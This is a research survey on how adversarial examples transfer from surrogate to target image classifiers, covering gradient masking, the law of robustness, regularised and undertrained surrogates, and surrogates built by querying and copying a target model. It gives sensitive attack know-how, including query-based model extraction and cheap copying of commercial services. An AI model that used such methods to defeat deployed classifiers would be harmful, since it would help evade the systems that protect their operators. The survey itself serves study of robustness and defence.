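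A network's gradients can shrink without its decision boundary moving at all. Most image classifiers train with the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. With two classes, let s be the correct label's lead in score. Then

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

∇ₓL = −(1 − p) · ∇ₓs

When the network is very confident, 1 − p is close to zero and so is the loss gradient, however steeply the scores change. Suppose the lead is 5, so that 1 − p is 0.0067. Multiplying every score by four doesn't change any predicted label, but it raises the lead to 20, reduces 1 − p to about 0.000000002, and makes the loss gradient roughly 800,000 times smaller. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can then round p to exactly 1. This makes the computed gradient zero, so an attack that follows the gradient's sign leaves the image unchanged. An attack that works on the scores themselves,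 as the Carlini-Wagner attack usually does, avoids this problem.

This may be what happened in the widened networks. In a separate experiment with growing training sets, Sun and colleagues attributed shrinking gradients to rising confidence. But resistance to the Carlini-Wagner attack eventually rose in that experiment too, so small gradients can also accompany real robustness.

A network can also look robust because it has adapted to one attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained the wide ResNet on one-step perturbations, it correctly classified 90.3% of unperturbed images, 95.1% of images perturbed by that one-step attack, and 0% of images perturbed by PGD.

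Weak gradients in the target do not protect it from a transfer attack, because the attacker computes the perturbation on the surrogate. The attack's success depends on how far away the target's decision boundary is in the direction of that perturbation. The gains that Sun and colleagues measured against PGD therefore may not carry over to transfer attacks. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, the wide network with standard training kept 32.7% accuracy against a one-step attack computed from its own gradients, but only 21.3% against one computed on another wide network. Weak gradients in the target could explain why the transfer attack did better, although a surrogate of the same design should have the same problem.

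The Carlini-Wagner result is also inconclusive, because the attack in its usual form has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. If wider networks needed larger perturbations, the attack might still fool the same share of images.

### The law of robustness

There is also a theoretical reason to expect large networks to be more robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a model with too few parameters cannot both fit its training data very closely and be smooth. Their measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of distance in the input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the law is

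Lipschitz constant ≥ √(n · d / p)

for n training examples, d input dimensions and p parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. A model with 50,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 55 by this formula, and it would take about 154 million parameters to bring the minimum down to 1. The omitted constants make these figures a guide to scale only.

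The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L is therefore unlikely to match n random labels, and the probability that it matches all of them is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions. For at least one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

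The law applies only when the average squared training error is below the noise level, the error that even the best possible function would make on new data. To get below it, a model has to fit noise in the training labels, so its output must change sharply between similar inputs with conflicting labels. An underfitted network doesn't have to do this. For example, a constant function has one parameter and a Lipschitz constant of zero, but it doesn't contradict the law because it fits the data badly. The law therefore doesn't imply that a very small network such as LeNet is less smooth than a large one. It is more relevant to networks that are just big enough to fit their data.

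Even where Bubeck and Sellke's law applies, having enough parameters is necessary for smoothness but doesn't guarantee it. The Lipschitz constant also measures the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small, so the law does little to constrain the slope at a typical image.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with results from Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST networks. Accuracy on perturbed images jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law would suggest between 1 million and 10 million parameters if MNIST images vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions. They call this comparison highly speculative.

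Without isoperimetry, far fewer parameters may be needed. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a bound of order √(n/p) for any data distribution, so about as many parameters as examples might be enough. Bubeck and Sellke also left open how their law relates to error on new, perturbed inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer, starting from another bound for arbitrary data, of order n^(1/d). That bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so it can't be used to rank targets by size. It is also very weak for images. For MNIST, with n = 60,000 examples and d = 784 pixels, n^(1/d) is about 1.01.

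### Recent measurements with standard training

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extend the law to classifiers by replacing the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which rescaling the scores doesn't change. They estimated this distance for fully connected and convolutional networks of increasing width, using several attacks and recording the smallest successful perturbation for each image. All the networks had reached at least 99% training accuracy.

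The distance generally grew with width on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is better evidence of real robustness than resistance to PGD at one fixed ε, but it still depends on how well the attacks work. Where no attack succeeded, von Berg and colleagues recorded the maximum perturbation they had tried, and they called the resulting average a conservative lower bound. It is a lower bound only if the attacks find the nearest adversarial example whenever one is within range. If they missed some, the estimate is too high, and most of the failures were on the largest networks, which came out as most robust.

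Training time also affected the result. Among eight-layer MNIST networks, the distance at first fell as width increased. The narrow networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest needed two, and longer training tends to push the boundary away from the images. When all of them trained for seven passes, distance increased with width throughout. On CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues excluded the narrowest eight-layer network because it had not reached 99% accuracy after 400 passes, so the evidence, like the law itself, does not cover networks that are too small for the task.

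*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models and found that attack success rates fell by about 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. However, the attacks were masks, image corruptions and changes of style, with no limit on how much they altered the image, and they did not use any network's gradients. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the drop may not be due to model size alone.

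Results for language models are less consistent. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked text classifiers with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters by appending ten tokens (words or parts of words) chosen using the model's gradients. They measured success only on texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three reward models, which score the answers of other language models. The one with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion.

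### Recent measurements with adversarial training

Capacity matters more in adversarial training than in standard training because the network has to classify every permitted version of each image correctly. When Mądry and colleagues trained MNIST networks on PGD perturbations, some of the smallest gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task with standard training.

Howe and colleagues found that larger language models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. *GRAPE* (2026) notes that larger image networks often do better under strong adversarial training, but cites evidence that shrinking a network's last stage can improve robustness. So even with adversarial training, the number of parameters alone does not predict how hard a target is to fool.

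### Isolating the target's contribution

Except for Mądry and colleagues' tests, these experiments measure robustness to direct attacks or to image changes made without a surrogate. To measure how much a target's size contributes to failed transfer, an experimenter should perturb each image once using a fixed surrogate, then test targets of many widths on the same perturbed images. The targets should share a design, a training set and a training procedure, including the penalty on their weights, because Demontis and colleagues found that less complex targets are harder to fool. The experimenter should count only images that every target classifies correctly before perturbation, and should train several targets at each width.

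The whole test then needs repeating with surrogates of several sizes. If transfer to wide targets falls by a similar amount for every surrogate, the targets are harder to fool in general. If transfer falls only for small surrogates, the cause is the surrogate or its mismatch with the target. Mądry and colleagues' grid has this structure, but it uses only two widths and unfiltered images.

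## Experiments that change generalisation and keep the architecture

Reducing overfitting in an overfitted surrogate often improves transfer, even when the architecture stays the same. The changes that reduce overfitting also tend to smooth the surrogate's loss or bring its gradients closer to the target's. In experiments that separate these effects, transfer depends more on smoothness and gradient alignment than on test error or the generalisation gap.

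### What a fixed architecture rules out

Surrogates of different sizes usually differ in design as well. Training the same architecture in two ways keeps size and design fixed, so both surrogates resemble the target's design equally closely.

Even with the architecture fixed, an experimenter can't change generalisation on its own. Methods such as penalising large weights, ending training early or altering the training images all have side effects. A weight penalty, for example, might lower test error and also make the gradients steadier, with only the steadier gradients helping the attack. Comparing several methods helps because their side effects differ. If generalisation drives transfer, transfer should improve whenever generalisation does, whichever method is used, and larger improvements in generalisation should produce larger improvements in transfer.

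### Regularisation at similar test accuracy

Demontis and colleagues trained several classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, each in two versions that differed in how strongly training penalised complexity. Both neural networks, for example, had two hidden layers of 50 neurons, but only one had a penalty on its weights. The other classifiers were logistic regression, ridge classifiers and two kinds of support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both classes.

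The team trained each target on 5,900 digits and each surrogate on a different 5,900, and repeated the whole experiment on ten random splits of the data. The attack limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The statistical tests used a length of 1, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.036 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

For all five kinds of classifier, the more heavily regularised version was the better surrogate, with p-values below 0.01. With ten repetitions, the test can give a p-value that low only if the same version does better every time. The reported rates include digits that the target already misclassified, but those affect both versions about equally.

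The result was similar for Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app to make it look harmless. The p-values for logistic regression and the neural network rose to 0.02, which corresponds to nine wins out of ten.

The paired versions had similar test accuracy, so differences in test error are unlikely to explain these results. The generalisation gap may still have differed, because an unregularised network usually fits its training data more closely. The regularised surrogates also had more stable losses, and their gradients aligned better on average with the targets'. Regularisation seems to have reduced variance in the gradients without much effect on test accuracy.

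Some surrogates in the digit experiment were trained on only 20% of their data, or 1,180 digits. Adversarial examples from the regularised ones still transferred about as well as they did with the full data. Less data normally means higher test error, so this suggests that adversarial examples can still transfer when the surrogate is somewhat less accurate. The evidence is weak because telling 8s from 9s may need few examples, so accuracy may not have fallen much.

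Regularisation made networks more useful as surrogates, but the heavily regularised versions also had smaller input gradients and were harder to fool in direct attacks. An experiment that regularised both the surrogate and the target would therefore mix a change that helps the attacker with one that hinders them.

These networks were tiny by modern standards but had plenty of capacity for their easy task. Each had about 42,000 weights, or roughly seven per training image, so the experiment doesn't test surrogates with too little capacity.

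### Reducing the generalisation gap

Wang and Farnia tested the effect of generalisation on transfer. They used AlexNet and Inception surrogates to attack VGG-16 and ResNet-18 targets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They trained the surrogate on one half of each training set and the target on the other, so that the two networks could not both learn quirks of the same images. They measured transfer only on images that the target had classified correctly before the attack.

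One of their two interventions was spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector. It replaces a weight matrix W, whose spectral norm is ‖W‖, with

W / max(1, ‖W‖/β)

This leaves the matrix unchanged if ‖W‖ is at most β and otherwise scales it down so that its norm equals β. The results below use β = 1.

The other intervention was early stopping. Wang and Farnia kept the network from the point where it did best on held-out images from the test set, instead of training for all 100 passes through the data.

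The table shows the generalisation gap in percentage points and the transfer rate to VGG-16, before and after each intervention, for surrogates and attacks based on PGD.

| Dataset and surrogate | Gap, spectral normalisation | Transfer, spectral normalisation | Gap, early stopping | Transfer, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 54.5 → 34.2 | 10.5% → 16.2% | 57.9 → 6.1 | 9.8% → 15.4% |
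| CIFAR-10, Inception | 50.8 → 25.8 | 10.4% → 15.0% | 51.7 → 7.3 | 12.7% → 19.8% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 78.9 → 60.1 | 22.9% → 32.3% | 76.4 → 9.1 | 25.2% → 29.4% |
| CIFAR-100, Inception | 60.2 → 49.4 | 30.3% → 33.0% | 64.6 → 13.7 | 28.3% → 33.0% |
| SVHN, AlexNet | 29.8 → 19.9 | 21.1% → 27.6% | 30.7 → 3.0 | 21.1% → 25.6% |
| SVHN, Inception | 34.2 → 11.5 | 19.3% → 33.9% | 34.1 → 5.7 | 20.7% → 29.8% |

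Transfer improved in every row, and against ResNet-18 too. This is the best experimental support for the idea that adversarial examples transfer better from surrogates that generalise better. The architecture never changed, so it can't explain the improvement.

The sizes of the improvements fit less well with the idea that a smaller generalisation gap improves transfer. Averaged over the six rows, early stopping cut the gap by 45 points and raised transfer by 5.9, while spectral normalisation cut the gap by only 18 points but raised transfer by 7.3. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the two interventions raised transfer by almost the same amount, although early stopping cut the gap by more than twice as much. If the gap were what mattered, early stopping should have raised transfer much more than spectral normalisation did.

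Spectral normalisation could also help an attack directly by changing the surrogate. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that limiting how much each layer can stretch its input also limits how sharply the network's output can change. They attribute the gain in transfer to the smoother loss that results.

A further complication is that Wang and Farnia used adversarial training for their surrogates, so the gap they measured was probably in accuracy on perturbed images. AlexNet's gap of 54.5 points means that its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 45.5%, whereas even LeNet gets 76.9% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right. Networks in adversarial training are prone to a kind of overfitting in which they become better at resisting perturbations of their training images and worse at resisting perturbations of new ones.

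Early stopping must have reduced the generalisation gap mostly by lowering training accuracy, because AlexNet's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 could hardly have risen by 50 points. Wang and Farnia show that severe overfitting in adversarial training harms transfer, but they leave open whether the same is true of standard training, where surrogates usually have much smaller gaps.

### Stopping before the surrogate generalises best

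In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Chris Miller and Soroush Vosoughi trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 in the standard way for 90 epochs (passes through the data) and saved each network after every epoch. They called a network fully trained at the epoch with the lowest loss on held-out images, which was always between epochs 80 and 89. Undertrained networks came from earlier epochs and had higher held-out loss, so they generalised worse by that measure.

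Adversarial examples from the undertrained surrogates transferred much better. With a many-step attack and an ε of about 13 on the 0–255 scale, examples from the fully trained ResNet-18 reduced a GoogLeNet target's accuracy to 35.4%, while those from the best undertrained version reduced it to 5.6%. The estimated transfer rate, corrected for the target's ordinary errors, rose from 63% to 94%. For the other four targets, it rose from 74–77% to at least 97%.

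Picking the best of many epochs slightly exaggerates the benefit, but it can't explain differences this large. The best epoch was also about the same for different targets under most attacks, so an attacker could find it by testing on their own networks.

On ImageNet, undertrained surrogates did better in 22 of 25 pairs of surrogate and target, though usually by a smaller margin. All three exceptions used MobileNetV2 as the surrogate.

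Early stopping means different things in these two sets of experiments. Wang and Farnia stopped training when performance on held-out images was best, a point at which Miller and Vosoughi would call the network fully trained. Together, the experiments suggest that adversarial examples transfer better from the best-generalising network than from an overfitted one and, with standard training, better still from a network taken at an even earlier epoch.

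The second gain seems to depend on standard training. When Miller and Vosoughi used one adversarially trained ResNet-18 to attack another, intermediate epochs had no advantage if the networks were robust. This doesn't contradict the results of Wang and Farnia, who compared against a badly overfitted network and attacked targets with standard training.

Loss curvature explains transfer better than generalisation does. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the input changes, so low curvature means a smooth loss. In four of the five architectures, curvature reached a local minimum at about the best epoch for transfer. The exception was MobileNetV2, which also benefited least from undertraining.

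Miller and Vosoughi checked this interpretation with a momentum attack, which is better at escaping small peaks in the surrogate's loss. Momentum helped more at epochs when curvature was higher (average correlation 0.86), so an undertrained surrogate seems to have fewer peaks where an ordinary attack can get stuck.

Gradient alignment also explains part of the pattern. It jumped after epoch 30, when transfer also improved, but for many pairs it stayed high later while transfer got worse. A regression on alignment, curvature and a constant for each surrogate architecture explained 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy under attack.

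Both changes may be due to the learning rate rather than the length of training. The surrogates' learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, fell to a tenth of its previous value at epoch 30 and again at epoch 60. Alignment jumped after the first cut, and the second may have contributed to the later rise in curvature. Training with different schedules, or with a constant rate, would help to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the number of epochs.

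### Mildly robust surrogates

Springer and colleagues reported in 2021 that training a surrogate on very slightly perturbed images also improves it. This result is surprising because effective perturbations should be harder to find using a surrogate that resists them.

Zhang and colleagues studied how adversarial training of the surrogate affects transfer, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Transfer rose as the training perturbations grew from zero, then fell once they became large. At an attack ε of 8, adversarially training the ResNet-18 raised its transfer to VGG-16 from 71.4% to 82.7% but slightly lowered its transfer to DenseNet-121. On ImageNette, transfer from the ResNet-50 to MobileNetV2 rose from 18.3% to 59.3%.

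Part of the explanation is that adversarial training makes the loss smoother. Suppose training allows perturbations up to length r, and that the unperturbed image x already sits at a local minimum of the loss. The worst loss within that distance is then roughly

L(x) + ½ · σ · r²

where σ is the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction. Adversarial training minimises this worst-case loss, so it penalises curvature, and doubling r makes the penalty four times as large. If the image isn't at a minimum, there is also a term for the length of the gradient, which training will push down as well.

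Zhang and colleagues found that smoothness improved quickly at small values of r and then levelled off, while gradient alignment with ordinary targets declined gradually throughout. They suggest that mild adversarial training helps because the surrogate gains a lot of smoothness for a small loss of alignment. Stronger training adds little smoothness, and the continuing loss of alignment eventually outweighs the gain.

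They attribute the decline in alignment to the change in training data. A surrogate that learns from heavily perturbed images is trained on a slightly different problem from a target that learns from ordinary ones. To test this, they tried other methods that alter the training data.

### When a smaller gap goes with worse transfer

Data augmentation is a standard way to make a classifier generalise better. Zhang and colleagues tried four methods that alter the images, the labels or both. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image onto another and combines the labels in proportion. Cutout hides a region of the image. Label smoothing changes only the label, giving the wrong classes a small share of it.

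They compared these with methods that penalise steep gradients directly and leave the data unchanged. One method penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and another penalises the gradients of the network's scores (the Jacobian). The table covers attacks on VGG-16 made with ResNet-18 surrogates, on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8. For augmentation, the transfer column gives the range between the mildest and strongest versions.

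| Surrogate's training | Smoothness compared with standard training | Gradient alignment | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 0.141 | 71.4% |
| CutMix | mostly worse | 0.036 | 15.7% to 37.6% |
| Mixup | mostly worse | 0.035 | 27.6% to 49.1% |
| Label smoothing | better | 0.047 | 44.8% to 46.8% |
| Cutout | mostly worse | 0.103 | 53.1% to 71.9% |
| Adversarial training | better | 0.139 | 82.7% |
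| Input-gradient penalty | much better | 0.139 | 93.2% |
| Jacobian penalty | much better | 0.185 | 91.3% |

Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller generalisation gap does not imply better transfer. The strong augmentations that produced the smallest gaps also produced the worst surrogates. Because the architecture was the same throughout, this is a clear counterexample to a general rule that reducing the gap improves transfer.

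It also undermines the second step of the original explanation, in which better generalisation leads to better gradient alignment. Mixup and CutMix reduce alignment to about a quarter of its usual value. One likely reason is that a network can get better at classifying new images by learning features that a target trained without augmentation doesn't use.

Smoothness and alignment seem to matter separately. The input-gradient penalty left alignment almost unchanged, at 0.139 compared with 0.141, but made the loss much smoother and raised transfer by nearly 22 points. Label smoothing also made the loss smoother, but it reduced alignment by two thirds, and transfer fell.

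Zhang and colleagues measured smoothness by averaging the greatest curvature at each image. This average depends on the scale of the loss, which may affect the label-smoothing result. Dividing the loss by ten would make the curvature ten times smaller, but an attack that uses only the gradient's sign would produce the same perturbation. Curvature relative to the length of the gradient would better measure how much the attack's direction changes along the way.

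### Flat regions of the loss

Flatness is about the weights, while smoothness is about the input. A trained network lies in a flat region if small changes to its weights hardly raise its training loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for such regions by minimising the worst loss among nearby weights:

minimise over θ: the maximum of L(θ′) over all θ′ within distance ρ of θ

Here L is the loss averaged over the training data. SAM is known for improving test accuracy, so if it also improves transfer, better generalisation could appear to be the cause.

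On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that SAM raised transfer to VGG-16 from 71.4% to 94.1%. SAM smoothed the loss less than the input-gradient penalty did but usually gave better transfer. On ImageNette, the penalty usually did better. Greater smoothness therefore doesn't guarantee better transfer, which qualifies Demontis and colleagues' advice to prefer strongly regularised surrogates.

SAM was particularly effective at raising alignment, which went from 0.141 to 0.196 with the VGG-16 target. Combining SAM with the Jacobian penalty raised alignment to 0.219 and transfer to 96.6%. Zhang and colleagues offer a tentative explanation based on work that treats SAM as an approximation to averaging over many plausible networks. If that is right, SAM may reduce gradient variance with one surrogate, as averaging does with several.

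An attacker can also use flatness by attacking a collection of nearby networks. Gubri and colleagues proposed in 2022 to continue training a surrogate at a high, constant learning rate, save networks along the way and attack them all. Zhang and colleagues tried this against DenseNet-121, with an ε of 4 and the harder goal of producing a chosen wrong label, and the success rate rose from 36.4% to 53.4%. A single surrogate trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty reached 64.5%.

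When the same procedure started from a good surrogate, a network trained with SAM, and continued with ordinary training steps, the attack's success rate fell from 55.8% to 51.3%. So the quality of the region seems to matter more than how widely the attacker samples it.

Zhang and colleagues compared two public versions of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 as surrogates, and adversarial examples from the clearly less accurate version transferred better. The usual version classified 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly and the SAM version 80.2%. At ε = 16, transfer to DenseNet-121 was 37.6% from the usual version and 69.9% from the SAM version.

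SAM may not explain the whole difference in transfer, because the usual version was trained on a larger dataset and on strongly augmented images. But the two surrogates have the same architecture, and adversarial examples from the one with 4.3 points more test error transferred almost twice as well.

### Does generalisation cause transfer or accompany it?

Several of these experiments separate generalisation from smoothness and alignment. Strong augmentation reduced the generalisation gap but harmed transfer, while undertraining raised held-out loss but improved transfer. Demontis and colleagues kept test accuracy about the same and still found a consistent difference between surrogates. In each case, the better surrogates had smoother or more stable losses, better-aligned gradients, or both.

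Zhang and colleagues also calculated correlations across their surrogates, separately for each target and each ε:

| Property of the surrogate | Correlation with transfer, CIFAR-10 | Correlation with transfer, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | −0.26 to 0.29 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
| Smoothness | 0.42 to 0.77 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Gradient alignment | 0.59 to 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

Smoothness and alignment together explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in transfer. Adding test accuracy and the attack's success rate on the surrogate never raised that share by more than 5 percentage points.

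On CIFAR-10, smoothness mattered more and alignment mattered less as ε grew. This makes sense because the surrogate's gradient must stay useful over a greater distance when the perturbation is larger.

These correlations can't prove that smoothness and alignment cause transfer. The surrogates come from a limited set of training methods, and a method that improves both properties might improve transfer for a different reason. Alignment is also almost part of the definition of transfer, because for small perturbations it determines how much of the white-box effect remains. An explanation based on alignment would still need to account for why some surrogates are better aligned than others.

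Generalisation probably matters for transfer when the surrogate is badly overfitted. Fitting chance patterns in the training data can raise test error and add noise to the gradients, so reducing this overfitting should improve both accuracy and transfer. This would explain the gains that Wang and Farnia found. Better generalisation would then be a sign that the surrogate has lost some of this noise, but not a reliable one when training changes which features the surrogate uses.

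### What overfitted surrogates can tell us about underfitted ones

Unlike the surrogates of Wang and Farnia, a network too small to fit its training data already has a small generalisation gap, and its errors are mostly bias. Regularisation can't supply the features such a network lacks and may leave it with even fewer. So there is no reason to expect spectral normalisation or early stopping to turn LeNet into a good surrogate.

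The weak correlation between accuracy and transfer doesn't apply to such networks either. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept their surrogates fairly accurate. For instance, their CIFAR-10 networks trained with gradient penalties or SAM all scored between 90.1% and 95.4%. Accuracy can't explain much of the variation in transfer over such a narrow range, and LeNet's 76.9% is far below it.

Zhang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the probability of transfer, and this bound falls as the surrogate's test error rises. It depends on the worst gradient alignment across all inputs, so it is more useful for identifying relevant factors than for predicting transfer rates. But it is consistent with their view that an inaccurate network makes a poor surrogate.

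Undertrained networks are the closest analogue to a small surrogate. Stopping training early, like removing parameters, lowers a network's effective complexity as Nakkiran and colleagues define it. When Miller and Vosoughi used one ResNet-18 to attack another, adversarial examples transferred best from surrogates trained for between 20 and 40 epochs, and less well from those trained for fewer or more.

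Within a single architecture, transfer can suffer when the surrogate has learned too little or trained for too long. The comparison with small networks is imperfect, because a partly trained ResNet-18 can represent features that LeNet may never learn. The features it learns early may also be the ones that other networks share, whereas a small network may be limited to different ones however long it trains.

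## Surrogates trained on the target's answers or compressed from it

An attacker who can query the target can submit images, record the answers and train the surrogate to reproduce them, instead of learning the task independently. Adversarial examples made on small surrogates trained this way can fool the target at high rates, even when the surrogates classify ordinary images badly. When the examples fail to transfer, poorly chosen queries and weak training are often more to blame than a lack of capacity.

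### Copying the target instead of learning the task

When a surrogate learns from the target's labels, the target's mistakes count as correct answers. If the target labels a certain 4 as a 9, a perfect copy does the same, which adds to the copy's test error but is what the attacker wants. Disagreement, the share of inputs on which the two networks give different labels, therefore measures the surrogate's error better than test error does.

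Write D(s) for the disagreement between a surrogate s and the target, s* for the best possible network of the surrogate's design, and ŝ for the network the attacker ends up with. Then

D(ŝ) = D(s*) + [ D(ŝ) − D(s*) ]

D(s*) measures what the surrogate's design cannot represent, so no number of queries will reduce it. The bracketed term measures what the surrogate could represent but has not learned, either because the queries did not reveal it or because training failed to pick it up. The two terms play much the same roles as bias and variance in ordinary training.

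Queries can also supply information that natural images lack. In the earlier invented example, an attacker could submit images that vary widely in the inputs where the noisy surrogate has stray weights. The target's answer would stay the same, which would let the attacker correct those weights, but these queries would not improve the one-feature surrogate.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the attack as feasible if the surrogate has enough capacity to approximate the target. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* adds that transfer improves as the surrogate learns the target's decision boundary more accurately, so the attacker can raise the success rate with effort. Neither claim specifies how accurate the copy must be, or on which inputs.

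### A surrogate from a few thousand queries

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave a procedure that needs only the target's top label and about 100 starting images:

1. Ask the target to label the images.
2. Train the surrogate from scratch on those labels.
3. Make a new image from each existing one.
4. Add the new images to the set and repeat.

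The third step uses the surrogate's own gradients:

new image = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_y(x))

Here y is the label the target gave to x, F_y is the surrogate's output for that label, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1 for pixel values from 0 to 1. The new images lie in the directions in which the surrogate's output changes fastest. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

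They tested the procedure on MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on 50,000 MNIST digits without revealing its design. The network reached 94.97% accuracy. One surrogate started from 150 MNIST test images and the other from 100 digits the team drew on a laptop trackpad.

| Starting images | Surrogate's accuracy after six rounds | Transfer rate, one-step attack, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
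| 150 MNIST digits | 81.2% | 84.2% |
| 100 hand-drawn digits | 67.0% | 78.7% |

The transfer rates include digits that MetaMind's network already misclassified, but removing them would lower the rates by only about 1 point. The second surrogate got a third of the digits wrong, yet its adversarial examples transferred almost as well as the first's. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, adversarial examples from a surrogate with 60.1% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from two surrogates with 71.4%. Papernot and colleagues concluded that a surrogate's accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated.

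These perturbations were large, since an ε of 0.3 lets each pixel change by 30% of its range, so the rates can't be compared directly with LeNet's 29% on CIFAR-10. They do show that adversarial examples can still transfer from a surrogate with high test error when its errors come from learning the target with few queries.

### Agreement is not transfer

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, measured agreement and transfer separately. They gave the surrogate the same architecture as the target, so capacity could not limit how well it copied. They measured agreement on images that neither network had seen, and averaged the scores over classes so that rare traffic signs counted as much as common ones. They measured transfer by perturbing the attacker's starting images, with an ε of 64 out of 255, and counted only cases where the target gave the wrong label the attacker had chosen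 in advance.

| Dataset | How the attacker made new queries | Agreement | Transfer to a chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Method of Papernot and colleagues | 95.1% | 10.6% |
| MNIST | Steps towards random classes | 97.9% | 39.3% |
| GTSRB | Method of Papernot and colleagues | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| GTSRB | Steps towards random classes | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB | Random changes of colour | 62.5% | 27.5% |

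Each surrogate learned from 100,000 to 111,000 queries. The last two rows differ only in how the attacker made new images, and adversarial examples from the surrogate that agreed more with the target transferred less than a third as often. Colour changes resemble natural differences in lighting, so they probably help the surrogate match the target's labels on real photographs. Steps along the surrogate's gradients produce images that test the target in directions an adversarial perturbation might take.

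On MNIST, Juuti and colleagues' method raised the surrogate's agreement with the target by less than 3 points over Papernot and colleagues' method, but nearly quadrupled the transfer of adversarial examples. Some of that gain came from better training settings, which Juuti and colleagues tuned on the starting images and Papernot and colleagues kept fixed.

More detailed answers from the target have a similar effect. With 50 starting MNIST images per class and no synthetic ones, adversarial examples from surrogates trained on the target's labels changed its answer on 48% of images, compared with 65% for surrogates trained on its full list of probabilities. The surrogates' agreement with the target rose by at most 3 percentage points. Unlike a label, probabilities indicate how near an image is to the decision boundary as well as which side it is on, and a surrogate needs that information to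 reproduce the target's slope.

Much work on copying networks measures only accuracy. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) trained surrogates on the target's probabilities for images unrelated to its training data, and judged them by how well they did the target's task. The surrogates performed well even with a different architecture, and a reasonable copy of one commercial image service cost as little as $30 to make. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) confirmed that the method works across architectures when both networks start from pre-trained versions. Juuti and colleagues point out that such networks are correlated before the attacker sends any queries, so these results are weaker evidence of what queries alone can achieve.

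*D-ADD* (2025) observes that copies made for adversarial attacks are much less accurate than copies made to replace the target, because the attacker aims to approximate the target's decision boundaries. A copy's accuracy may therefore not predict how well it works as a surrogate for an attack.

Many different surrogates can also agree with the target about equally often. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) generates such surrogates by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of one copied network's units, 5,000 times at each of ten settings. Comparing transfer rates across variants with equal agreement would show how much an attacker's success depends on which variant they have.

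### Does a smaller surrogate copy less well?

Papernot and colleagues trained nine surrogate designs against a target with two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by two fully connected layers. The table shows five of the designs, with parameter counts estimated from the listed layers. The attack used an ε of 0.4.

| Surrogate | Parameters | Accuracy | Transfer rate |
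|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the target | over 500,000 | 82.8% | 75.7% |
| Two convolutional layers, no hidden fully connected layers | under 40,000 | 78.3% | 61.2% |
| Three fully connected layers | 240,000 | 71.3% | 43.5% |
| Two wider fully connected layers | 990,000 | 69.0% | 47.0% |
| Three wider fully connected layers | 1.4 million | 70.8% | 54.5% |

The surrogate with under 40,000 parameters beat one with about 35 times as many. The four designs missing from the table all had at least one convolutional layer and had transfer rates of 62% to 66%. Having convolutional layers, as the target does, evidently mattered more than size.

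Across the nine surrogates, accuracy and transfer correlate at about 0.88, which seems to contradict what Papernot and colleagues concluded from the traffic signs. Most of the correlation comes from the three designs without convolutional layers, which scored lowest on both measures. Among the five convolutional surrogates that did not copy the target's design, the more accurate ones transferred no better.

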